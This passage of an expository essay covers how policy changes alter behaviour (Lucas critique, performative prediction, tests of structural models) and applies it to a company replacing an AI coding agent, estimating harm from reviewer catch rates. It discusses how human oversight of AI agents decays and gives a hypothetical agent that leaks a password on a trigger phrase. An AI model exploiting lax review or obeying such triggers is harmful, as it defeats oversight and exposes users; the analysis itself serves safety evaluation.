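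Fujiwara and Pagan accept the theorem but doubt that economists can estimate what it requires. The small model has three kinds of shock, two of them policy shocks, but only two observed series, so the data alone can't separate the three. In a slightly larger model, they score each shock from 0, if it can be recovered completely from the data, to 1, if the data contain no information about it. The news shock scores 0.91. In another case, reproducing the new rule requires six policy shocks. An economist with only two would estimate that inflation rises by 0.24 and then falls by 0.22, when it actually rises by 0.49 and then by 0.23.

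Fujiwara and Pagan also question instrument sufficiency. Suppose a surprise rate rise damages confidence or credit, and so lowers inflation in the next period other than through the interest rate. In their example, the method then predicts inflation of −6.49 and −7.56, when the correct answers are still 1.99 and 1.00. The case is constructed, and they don't show that real economies behave this way, but it shows that a modest-looking failure of the condition can produce an answer with the wrong sign.

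Because shocks are scarce, McKay and Wolf choose the combination of them that comes closest to the new rule. Using two published series of monetary policy shocks, they could imitate four of five alternative policies quite accurately, but not a fixed interest rate. Researchers have to judge case by case whether the approximation is good enough.

More recent work tries to establish which questions economists can answer from the data alone. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2025), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, find that the available shocks mostly involve short-lived changes in interest rates. The data are therefore largely enough to evaluate short-lived changes of policy, and economists need a structural model only to extend the estimates to longer-lasting ones. This is close to Marschak's advice, since the model can leave out everything else, including what causes recessions.

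The extension can be very uncertain. For the inflation that began in 2021, Caravello and colleagues compare models that all fit the evidence on short-lived changes, so that evidence can't show which model is right. In the standard models, the central bank could have reduced inflation by making promises about future interest rates, with little or no short-run loss of output. In models where firms setting prices give less weight to the distant future, the same promises have much less effect.

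Wang (2024), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, defends the simpler method of adding a surprise in each period, but only for short and moderate interventions. The method is least reliable when the surprises are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people may conclude that the policy itself has changed. Replacing a company's agent with a more capable one is usually this kind of change. Brief trials in which reviewers expect the old agent to return next week are therefore weak evidence of how closely they will check the new one after a year.

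## Predicting how people and other systems will respond

A company may know that a new agent will change how its reviewers behave, but not by how much. In a version of the earlier example of reviewers relaxing, with larger error rates, the old agent gets 5 per cent of its changes wrong and the new agent 1 per cent. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the old agent's mistakes, 0.5 per cent of its changes cause harm. The new agent's figure is 0.1 per cent if reviewers stay as careful, but 0.6 per cent if they catch only 40 per cent of its mistakes.

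With an error rate e and a catch rate c, the harm rate is e × (1 − c). The new agent makes a fifth as many mistakes, so it is safer unless the share that reviewers miss grows more than fivefold, from 10 to over 50 per cent. An agent that got fewer than 0.5 per cent of its changes wrong would be safer than the old arrangement with no review at all. And if reviewers already missed 80 per cent of mistakes, the share couldn't grow fivefold, so the new agent would have to be an improvement. The risky case is the one in which review works well today and the new agent is better, but not good enough to do without it. (All this assumes that the new agent's mistakes are no more serious than the old one's.)

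### How closely people check reliable machines

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The share of dangerous commands missed therefore rose from about 83 to 95 per cent. This would increase harm by only a seventh, because testers already missed most dangerous commands early in a session.

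Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The decline could reflect fatigue as well as growing trust. Real users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's data also show users rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently push back on some kinds of request, and a catch rate measured on one kind may not apply to another.

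The experiment did not vary how reliable the agent was, but Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* did. It asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua measured by test scores from an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or always, and they knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI judged applications more accurately than those with the 85 per cent AI. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

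Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Examining an application properly takes a recruiter effort, while following the AI takes none. If the recruiter values that effort at a fifth of a correct decision, examining is worthwhile only when the AI leaves the probability that the candidate is good between 20 and 80 per cent. A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases in that range, so the recruiter examines fewer applications. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI can then fall as the AI improves, until the AI is so good that nobody needs to examine anything. In the model, a proper examination always gives the right answer, which exaggerates how much accuracy is lost when recruiters stop examining applications.

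Research on older kinds of automation mostly supports the idea that the catch rate, the share of an aid's errors that people notice, falls as the aid becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people with highly reliable aids are faster and more accurate overall, and that people often underestimate how reliable an aid is. These findings are compatible because overall accuracy also includes the cases the aid gets right, so a better aid can raise accuracy while lowering the catch rate. Dell'Acqua's result is more worrying because overall accuracy fell too, but it comes from a one-hour job with a bonus of at most $20. It makes a drop in the catch rate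 plausible, but a company can't use it to predict whether its own reviewers' catch rate would fall to 80 per cent or to 40.

### The distribution map

A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about, and they provide a general notation for such effects. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of situations and outcomes that arises once people act on that model. The function D is called the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a record z, the model's risk is

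R(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the data. For an agent, θ can describe the policy, and ℓ can be 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The old logs are then a sample from D(θ_old), but the company needs to know D(θ_new).

To connect the two distributions, Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar models produce similar data. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

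W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The right side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth, W₁ is the shortest average distance we would have to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other. A small ε means that the world responds weakly to a change of model, and if ε is zero it doesn't respond at all.

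### How far the risk can move

We can split the change in risk from an old model θ to a new one θ′ into two parts by adding and subtracting the new model's loss on the old data:

R(θ′) − R(θ) = [loss of θ′ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(θ)] + [loss of θ′ on D(θ′) − loss of θ′ on D(θ)]

In the first bracket the data stay fixed and the model changes. If moving θ by one unit changes the loss by at most L_θ, this part is at most L_θ × ‖θ′ − θ‖. In the second bracket the model stays fixed and the data respond. If moving a record by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z, then carrying the whole heap an average distance W₁ changes the average loss by at most L_z × W₁, and sensitivity limits W₁. Together:

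|R(θ′) − R(θ)| ≤ (L_θ + L_z × ε) × ‖θ′ − θ‖

The same factor appears in Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retrained classifiers. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also shows that limits on how fast the loss changes limit how fast the risk changes. If the logs have good coverage and no hidden confounding, an analyst can estimate the first bracket directly and needs the bound only for the response.

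In the opening example, let θ be the agent's error rate and z be 1 if a change causes harm. The loss is z, so L_θ is 0 and L_z is 1. Suppose ε is 0.1, meaning that a one-point change in the error rate moves the harm rate by at most a tenth of a point. The error rate falls by four points, so the harm rate moves by at most 0.4 points and ends up between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent. If reviewers always miss 10 per cent of mistakes, the harm rate falls by the full 0.4 points, to 0.1 per cent. But the bound also allows harm to nearly double, because it limits the size of the change but not its direction. Its upper limit of 0.9 per cent is only slightly tighter than the 1 per cent that follows from the fact that the harm rate can't exceed the error rate.

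The main obstacle is estimating ε. Logs from one deployment contain no information about it, and logs from two give only a lower limit, since the response may be stronger at other parameter values. The distance ‖θ′ − θ‖ also means little for large neural networks, because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and it is undefined if the new model has a different design.

Sometimes no finite ε exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change it a lot. A company that drops human review once an agent's error rate is below 2 per cent creates the same kind of jump.

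### What repeated retraining achieves

When the data change, people usually refit the model. If repeated refitting converges, it ends at a stable model, which is the best model for the data that result from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest risk after the world has responded to it.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows that a stable forecast can have a higher error than an unstable one. A coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. Starting from a forecast of 50 per cent, repeated retraining gives 70, then 74, then 74.8, and converges to 75. That forecast is stable because it makes the coin land heads 75 per cent of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83 per cent is too high, since the coin then lands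 heads only 77 per cent of the time, but its error is lower, at 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

Neither property of a risk model means that the agent is safe. If a model predicts harm in 0.6 per cent of changes and reviewers respond in a way that produces that rate, the model is stable and accurate, but the agent is still worse than its predecessor. An optimal risk model could even lower its prediction error by making harm more certain. To choose a safe agent, a developer has to minimise harm rather than the error in predicting it.

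Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss function curves upward around its minimum and β measures how quickly its slope changes as the data or parameters change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2, so three rounds are nearly enough to reach the stable model.

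Without such conditions, repeated retraining can cycle without converging. Suppose a forecast of high risk makes reviewers check everything, which prevents all harm, and a forecast of low risk makes them check nothing, which makes harm certain. A model retrained after each round will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 and will be wrong every time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls this kind of loop self-negating. A benign example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients likely to be readmitted. A loop can also be self-fulfilling, as when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient then dies.

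Repeated retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −10 and 10, the data respond with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Once the data have responded, the risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at the two ends of the range. But retraining picks the best model for the current data, which is θ = z, so it multiplies θ by 0.75 each time. Starting from θ = 10, the risk rises from −25 to about −14, then to about −8, and approaches 0, the highest possible value.

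Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2L_zε/γ of each other. Here that distance is 15, and every permitted model is within 10 of the stable one, so the theorem rules out none of them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers still tend to aim for stability. They can confirm that a model is stable by checking it on the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, they must know how every alternative would do on the data that alternative would produce.

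Retraining, like the weekly refitting of a risk model, comes too late for the decision at hand because it needs data from an agent already in use.

### When the environment responds to a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to policies that act many times in a row. The rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next both depend on the policy in use. Write M(π) for the environment that policy π produces, and V(π, M) for how well π does in environment M. Even perfect off-policy evaluation of the old logs gives V(π_new, M(π_old)), but the company needs V(π_new, M(π_new)).

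Suppose the change of policy shifts the probability of any event at the next step, for a given situation and action, by at most κ. By the coupling argument behind the simulation lemma, the old and new environments then diverge within H steps with probability at most H × κ, so an estimate of the risk of harm based on the old environment is off by at most that much. With κ at 0.002 and 50 steps, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the analyst's dynamics model is also off by 0.001 per step, the limit rises to 15 points.

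Mandal and colleagues use an example with one situation and two actions to show that a stable policy can earn less than the best one. If the policy picks action a with probability θ, then a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ. Always picking b is stable and earns 1/2. Picking a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8 on average, because using a makes b more valuable. Planting deliberate mistakes for reviewers to find might work similarly, since each one wastes time but may keep them alert for real mistakes. A developer who optimises against old data will see the wasted time but not any gain in alertness.

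They also prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the developer adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. For an environment with 25 situations, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of only 0.001, their formula gives a penalty coefficient of almost 1.9 million. The penalty would then be at least 900,000, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1, so the policy would spread almost evenly over everything it could do. The condition is sufficient and may be far stricter than necessary, but it provides no practical assurance about an actual agent. Retraining from a finite set of records also requires coverage in every round, because the developer sees each new environment only through the policy just deployed.

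*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments with too many situations to list individually, and bounds the distance between the stable and the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method that provably reaches the optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation. The method tries slightly altered policies, each in the environment that policy produces, and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the result.

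Their conditions make the method hard to use safely. Every policy must visit every situation with at least some minimum probability, including situations a safe policy would never enter, such as a database without its tables. The objective also rewards random choice strongly enough to outweigh the environment's response, so the method searches among policies that give every available action some minimum probability. A developer would have to remove irreversible actions before using it, and would still have to run the trial policies in the real environment or a very good simulation of it.

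### Memory, drift and pilot schemes

The basic distribution map assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. Real reviewers take time to adjust, so a short trial can be misleading. Suppose that, under the new agent in the opening example, the catch rate starts at 90 per cent and each week closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 40 per cent. After four weeks reviewers still catch 73 per cent of mistakes, and the harm rate is 0.27 per cent, little more than half the old rate. After 16 weeks the harm rate is above the old rate and still rising.

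*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies environments that depend on their own previous state as well as on the current policy, and gives conditions under which retraining still reaches an approximately stable policy. Farina and Perdomo's result also covers environments with memory, and it drops the requirement that the response be weak or smooth. It applies to no-regret learning methods, which in the long run do as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a developer keeps all the models such a method produces and picks among them at random, the mixture is approximately stable however the population responds.

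In the example of reviewers who check everything or nothing, no single model is stable. A half-and-half mixture of a forecast just above 1/2 and one just below it is stable, because harm then occurs half the time and no fixed forecast does better than 1/2. Mixtures are also useful where a single stable model exists, because finding it can be computationally intractable. But the guarantee covers only the average over all the models deployed, so any one of them may do badly, and a stable mixture may still be far from optimal.

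Sometimes a developer can measure the strength of the response from the retraining itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is a fixed part plus b times the current prediction. Under that assumption, two retrainings are enough to find b and the stable prediction, which is the one that retraining would leave unchanged, even if further retraining would never converge to it. Suppose a risk model predicts 2 harms per 1,000 changes, and retraining twice on fresh data gives 5 and then 3.5. The prediction rose by 3 and then fell by 1.5, so b is −1.5/3, or −0.5. Each extra predicted harm makes reviewers careful enough to prevent half a harm. The fixed part is 5 + 0.5 × 2, or 6, and the stable prediction is 6/1.5, or 4.

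However, the calculation requires everything except the prediction to stay the same. If the company also moved to easier tasks before the last retraining, part of the fall from 5 to 3.5 came from the easier tasks, and the ratio no longer measures only the reviewers' response. Lee and Zrnic model such cases by mixing data that change in response to the model with data that drift for outside reasons. A larger share of outside data makes retraining less likely to diverge, but the model must then track the drift, and retraining can keep up only if the drift is slow.

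A pilot scheme with a few teams has a further weakness, because both the pilot teams and the rest of the company may change their behaviour in response. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error. In the worst case, people in the sample behave in ways that confirm the model's predictions and everyone else behaves in ways that defeat them. For example, volunteers who know the company is watching might check an agent's work carefully, while later users don't. Rodemann and colleagues applied their bounds to German records of job seekers, where a prediction of long unemployment can lead to a place on a training course. The guarantee became weaker as the predictions moved more people into training, since it is harder to learn from a sample about a model that has large effects.

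### Replayed and reactive traffic

Engineers can build other road users' responses into tests of driving software. Mandal and colleagues mention that a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A simulator that replays recorded traffic leaves this out, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Those paths were partly responses to the car that made the recording. In a reactive simulator, a model of driver behaviour controls the other vehicles, so they can brake or give way.

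The choice between replaying other drivers' logged movements and simulating their reactions can reverse a safety ranking. For example, suppose two planners, the programs that choose a car's path, are each tested on 1,000 motorway merges. The cautious planner waits for large gaps and has five collisions in either simulator. The assertive planner enters 60 gaps that are safe only if the driver behind slows down. In replay nobody slows down in response, so it has 60 collisions and looks 12 times as dangerous. If real drivers fail to brake one time in 30, the assertive planner has two collisions in a reactive simulator and ranks ahead of the cautious one.

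Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the original car in, that driver will slow for the simulated car too, even if the simulated car approaches so hesitantly that a real driver would not have let it in.

A reactive simulator's results depend on how accurately it models other drivers. If the simulated drivers fail to brake one time in six, the assertive planner has ten collisions and drops back to second place. The ranking changes at one in 12, so engineers need to estimate the real failure rate well enough to tell whether it is above or below that. Recordings can help because they contain many examples of drivers braking for other cars, but those drivers were reacting to human drivers. If drivers learn that automated cars always yield, they may start to cut in front of them, and recordings made before such cars were common can't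 show how often.

### Adversaries

Some people change their behaviour to manipulate the system. Fybish and Susnjak give the mild example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because a high risk score brings extra care. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who alter details such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default without changing their true risk. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the difficulty of the change, and does best by shifting each detail in proportion to the weight the model gives it. Applicants therefore make the largest changes to the details that best predicted default in the old data.

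In that simulation the researchers knew the response because they had written it. An attacker's costs and aims are usually unknown, and past frequencies are then a very poor guide to what the attacker will do. The earlier limit of about 0.03 per cent, based on 10,000 harmless sessions, holds only if future sessions resemble the logged ones. Suppose an agent leaks a password whenever it reads a particular phrase that appears by chance in one session in a million. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 logged sessions contains the phrase, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

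Attacks may also start suddenly once they become profitable. Suppose an attempt costs 20 dollars, one attempt in 20 succeeds against the old agent, and a success is worth 100 dollars. An attempt then brings in 5 dollars on average, so attackers who want money don't try, and the logs show no attacks. The new agent is five times as hard to fool, but it holds credentials worth 10,000 dollars, so an attempt now brings in 100 dollars on average. After a hundred attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has succeeded, which makes the new agent less safe in use even though each attempt is less likely to succeed.

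Repeatedly retraining a filter on last month's attacks can fail to settle, because attackers can keep switching methods in response. Perdomo and colleagues note that the optimal model in their framework is the one a defender would choose by working out the adversary's best reply in advance. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. A company can rarely work out that reply precisely, but it can often see what would make an attack worthwhile. In the example, attacks on the new agent would no longer be profitable if narrower permissions kept the value of a successful attack below 2,000 dollars, though this would not deter someone who wanted only to cause damage.

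## Testing a structural model before relying on it

A model of decision-making can fit the old logs closely and still be wrong about how reviewers or attackers will respond to a new agent. Researchers choose a model's equations and often revise them until the model fits, so Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, don't regard a good fit to the original data as strong support for the model. A policy change allows a much harder test. Researchers fit the model to data from before the change, record its forecast, and compare it with what people did afterward.

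### Forecasting demand for a new railway

The best-known example is Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

Nobody had commuted by BART when the team did its first survey, so the researchers had to work from other kinds of travel. They asked workers how they got to work and estimated how cost, riding time, walking time and other features affected the choice. Each option gets a score V, and

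probability of choosing option i = exp(V_i) / sum of exp(V_j) over all options j

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes one version of the model, fitted to 771 workers who drove, shared a car or took the bus. In it, a minute of walking counted against an option as much as 2.7 minutes of riding a bus. To forecast BART's share, Train calculated its costs and travel times and added BART to each person's options. The formula assumes that a new option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two old ones, so someone who was three times as likely to drive as to take the bus would still be three times as likely after BART opened.

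| Trips to work | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART trips | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| BART trips, with walking to the station removed | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last row shows the famous match. After comparing the forecast with the outcome, Train removed the option of walking to a BART station, along with the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. The results are the ones McFadden reports. The full model predicted nearly twice the actual use of BART, which was still closer than the official forecast.

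McFadden admits that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. The close agreement was also partly luck. If four people were 0.6 per cent of the sample, the sample contained about 630 people, of whom about 39 travelled by BART without walking to it. With so few people, chance alone could move their share of the sample by nearly two percentage points either way.

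Train looked for the cause of the error. Two other models, which dropped the assumption about fixed ratios, still overpredicted the use of public transport by 22 and 35 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original. People didn't seem to mind a minute's walk to BART significantly more than a minute's walk to a bus. But something else about walking to BART, which the survey had not measured, put them off, and data from before the railway opened couldn't have revealed it.

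### School subsidies in Mexico

A randomised experiment gives a cleaner test because it shows what would have happened without the new policy. In 1998 Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families in some villages to keep their children in school. Cash benefits averaged about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, officials had randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to a control group.

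Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families in the control villages and to families in the other villages before payments began. None of these families was receiving the subsidy, but their records included children's wages. A child who goes to school gives up the chance to earn. If families treat all income alike, paying them 40 pesos for a child's attendance should have about the same effect as cutting the child's possible wage by 40 pesos. Todd and Wolpin could therefore use the relation between wages and attendance to predict how families would respond to a subsidy that none of them had received. The assumption that families treat all income alike may be wrong. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago relaxed it, but they needed data from after the programme started.

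About three-quarters of subsidised children aged 12 to 15 attended school, and the model's forecast was within one percentage point for both girls and boys. But most of these children would have attended anyway, so predicting how much the subsidy would raise attendance was harder. The experimental estimates of the rise for girls were between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. When Todd and Wolpin applied the model to the programme villages' records from the year before, it predicted a rise of 10.1 points. For the control villages, it predicted slightly less than 7.9.

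For boys, the model predicted a rise of similar size, but the measured rise was smaller and usually not distinguishable from zero. The model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points. Its forecast of boys' attendance may therefore have been accurate partly because these two errors cancelled out. Chance may partly explain the small measured rise, because the test covered only families without land, and in the full sample the subsidy's effect on boys was about as large as its effect on girls.

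The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for the girls and 8.4 for the boys. Fewer of these children went to school, so a government deciding whom to subsidise would particularly want to know how they would respond.

### Changing how a sales force is paid

A large American contact lens maker changed its pay scheme based on a structural model. The researchers had three years of sales and pay records for 87 salespeople, but no direct measure of effort. They assumed each salesperson weighed the effort of selling more against its effect on current and future pay. Under the old scheme, a good year could lead to a higher quota, which gave salespeople a reason to hold back.

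The researchers considered only new schemes that didn't adjust quotas to past sales. To evaluate a different adjustment rule, they would have needed to know what salespeople would expect from it, which they couldn't learn from the old records. Excluding schemes with such rules let them avoid the kind of forecast that the Lucas critique makes most doubtful.

When the firm adopted the recommendations, salespeople changed their behaviour as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $12 million a year. The researchers suggest that the true effect may have been larger, since the change coincided with the recession of 2009 and 2010. However, comparing revenue before and after the change can't isolate the scheme's effect as reliably as a comparison with control villages could in Mexico. The rise in revenue is also stronger evidence that the new scheme was an improvement than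 that the model could predict the effects of other schemes.

Testing a structural model against a simpler rival is more informative than testing it alone. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise of a firm that in 1982 offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. A structural model, which assumed that workers plan ahead, used only earlier data and predicted the bonus's effect better than a standard statistical model did. In Keane and Wolpin's study of young men's careers, the structural model forecast white-collar employment better than its rival but forecast blue-collar employment worse.

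### Structural forecasts that failed

Competition authorities sometimes use a structural model to predict whether a merger will raise prices. A firm that raises the price of one brand loses some customers to other brands. If it merges with the owner of one of those brands, it keeps the customers who switch to that brand, so a price rise becomes more profitable. Economists estimate from earlier sales how readily customers switch, then use the model to calculate prices after the merger.

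Weinberg and Hosken (2008), in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, tested this method on two American mergers, one combining the motor oils Pennzoil and Quaker State and the other combining the breakfast syrups Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth. For motor oil, the model typically predicted price rises of less than 5 per cent, and the actual rises were around 4 to 8 per cent. For syrup, it typically predicted rises of 5 to 20 per cent, but prices did not rise. An authority that relied on these predictions and could challenge only one of the mergers would have chosen the wrong one.

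Most estimates of how customers respond to prices had looked reasonable, so that check would have given little warning. Changes in demand after the mergers explained only a small part of the error. Changes in production costs could have explained the rest only if they had exceeded 15 per cent, which Weinberg and Hosken consider implausible. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, also found that standard simulations did not generally give accurate forecasts for airline mergers in the 1980s. Weinberg and Hosken put the average error for those mergers at 9 or 11 percentage points, depending on the demand model.

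A model that predicts the effects of one policy change well may not do so for the next. In a speech summarised by the Dallas Fed, Kehoe used Spain's entry into the European Union to show that applied general equilibrium models could do a good job. But Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, found that three prominent models of this type had greatly underestimated how much the North American Free Trade Agreement would increase trade, and had missed much of the difference between industries.

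### Checking whether a relation stayed the same in the past

When a policy has changed several times, an analyst can also check whether a relation changed with it. Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, use three equations that make this easy to follow:

- what people do: y(t+1) = γ × (the x they expect at t+1) + noise
- the policy: x(t+1) = λ × x(t) + noise
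- the relation in the data: y(t+1) = λγ × x(t) + noise

Here x is the policy setting, such as an interest rate, and λ measures how long its movements last. Suppose γ is 0.8. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, people expect a change in x to last longer, and the coefficient in the data rises from 0.40 to 0.72.

To test for this, the analyst finds a date when λ changed and checks whether the coefficient changed too. If it stayed the same, the relation survived that policy change. The analyst hopes to find that the policy variable is superexogenous, a term introduced by Engle, Hendry and Richard. This means that the analyst can estimate the relation without modelling the policy, and that the relation stays the same when the policy changes. A claim of superexogeneity always applies to a particular range of policy changes.

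A relation might pass for good reasons. Marcellino and Salmon argue that people who know policy may change can choose rules of behaviour that already allow for it, an objection that Christopher Sims had often made to Lucas. People may also respond to each policy setting as it comes, without trying to work out the rule behind it. For example, reviewers who follow a fixed checklist might catch the same share of mistakes whichever agent they review, provided the checklist suits the new agent's mistakes as well as the old one's.

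Economists still dispute whether the Lucas critique matters in actual economic data. Marcellino and Salmon cite work by Favero and Hendry and by Ericsson and Irons that challenges it on empirical grounds. This evidence is hard to interpret because a test can easily miss a real change in the relation if the policy changed only slightly.

Suppose an analyst has quarterly data for the 20 years before a policy change and the 20 years after it, and the random shocks to policy and to behaviour are equally large. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.48. A standard test at the 5 per cent level will detect this only about 9 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the analyst would need more than 400 years of data on each side of the change. If λ rises to 0.9 instead, the test will detect the change 84 per cent of the time with the original 40 years of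 data.

The test is therefore least reliable when past policy changes were small. An analyst who found no change in the coefficient when λ rose to 0.6 might conclude that 0.40 was safe to use for a policy with λ at 0.9, when the true figure would be 0.72. Before relying on a coefficient that appears stable, the analyst should calculate the smallest change the test could have detected.

### Training a neural network on simulated policies

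More recent experiments test whether a neural network can learn how people respond to policy without being given the equations. In a post written with Alex Imas, arpitrage describes training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated data. The data came from a New Keynesian model, a standard model of an economy in which prices adjust slowly and a central bank sets interest rates. The researchers then tested the network on versions of the economy with parameters not used in training.

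The network followed output, inflation and interest rates closely over 50 periods, though it slightly underpredicted the extremes. In a harder test, predicting the effect of a single shock, it usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes changed sign. In the forecasting test, a linear model based on past values, similar to those Lucas criticised, had a mean squared error about ten times the network's.

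That comparison favoured the network, because the researchers had given it the economy's parameters and the shocks in each period. After readers pointed this out, the researchers trained another network, giving it only the observed outcomes. It did substantially better than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. But in a linear economy with normally distributed shocks, no method can beat a Kalman filter that has the correct equations. If the simulated economy was like this, the result shows that the filter had the wrong equations, but not how close the network came to the best possible forecast.

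These networks trained on many simulated policies, whereas a company usually has records from only one or a few. In the earlier example, records from policies with λ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would show coefficients of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.56. A network could interpolate between these to predict 0.48 for a λ of 0.6, without modeling why the coefficient changes. Records from only the policy with λ at 0.5 would show just the 0.40. To predict the coefficient at another λ, the analyst has to trust the equations, which imply that γ is 0.40 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

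Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured the difference by training the same kinds of network on equal amounts of data from either one policy or many. The table shows the transformer's errors under a changed policy, relative to how much the economy's variables normally move.

| Simulated economy | Change of policy | Trained on one policy | Trained on many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy without slow price adjustment | Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
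| New Keynesian economy | Central bank responds twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The large error in the first row arose because the new spending policy moved the economy into conditions absent from the network's training data. In the New Keynesian economy, the stricter central bank kept conditions within a narrower range than before, so even training data from one policy included similar conditions. A good result there is weak evidence about how the network would perform under a policy that moves the economy into new conditions. In a larger model of two countries, training on many policies made NextLat, a network related to the transformer, slightly worse.

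Xu points out that the policies in the test lay within the range of those used for training, and that the study did not test the networks on a policy withheld entirely from training. Each simulated policy also required solving the economic model again, so the training data already contained the model's predictions of how people would respond. If those predictions were wrong, as McFadden's were about walking to the station, the networks would learn the same error.

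Even correct equations don't help much if the analyst solves them too crudely. Xu tested a linear approximation of the basic economy's own model. For shocks five times the normal size, its error was about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network trained on data from ordinary conditions.

### Forecasting across past versions of an AI agent

A company that has released several versions of an agent can use each version change to test its risk model. OpenAI has made forecasts across its own model releases, and the same idea works for a risk model that includes people's responses. For each past change, the analyst fits the model using only the logs from before it. The analyst can also use anything else the company could have known before release, such as the new version's error rate on a copy of the database. The analyst records the forecast before looking up what happened once reviewers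 had time to adjust.

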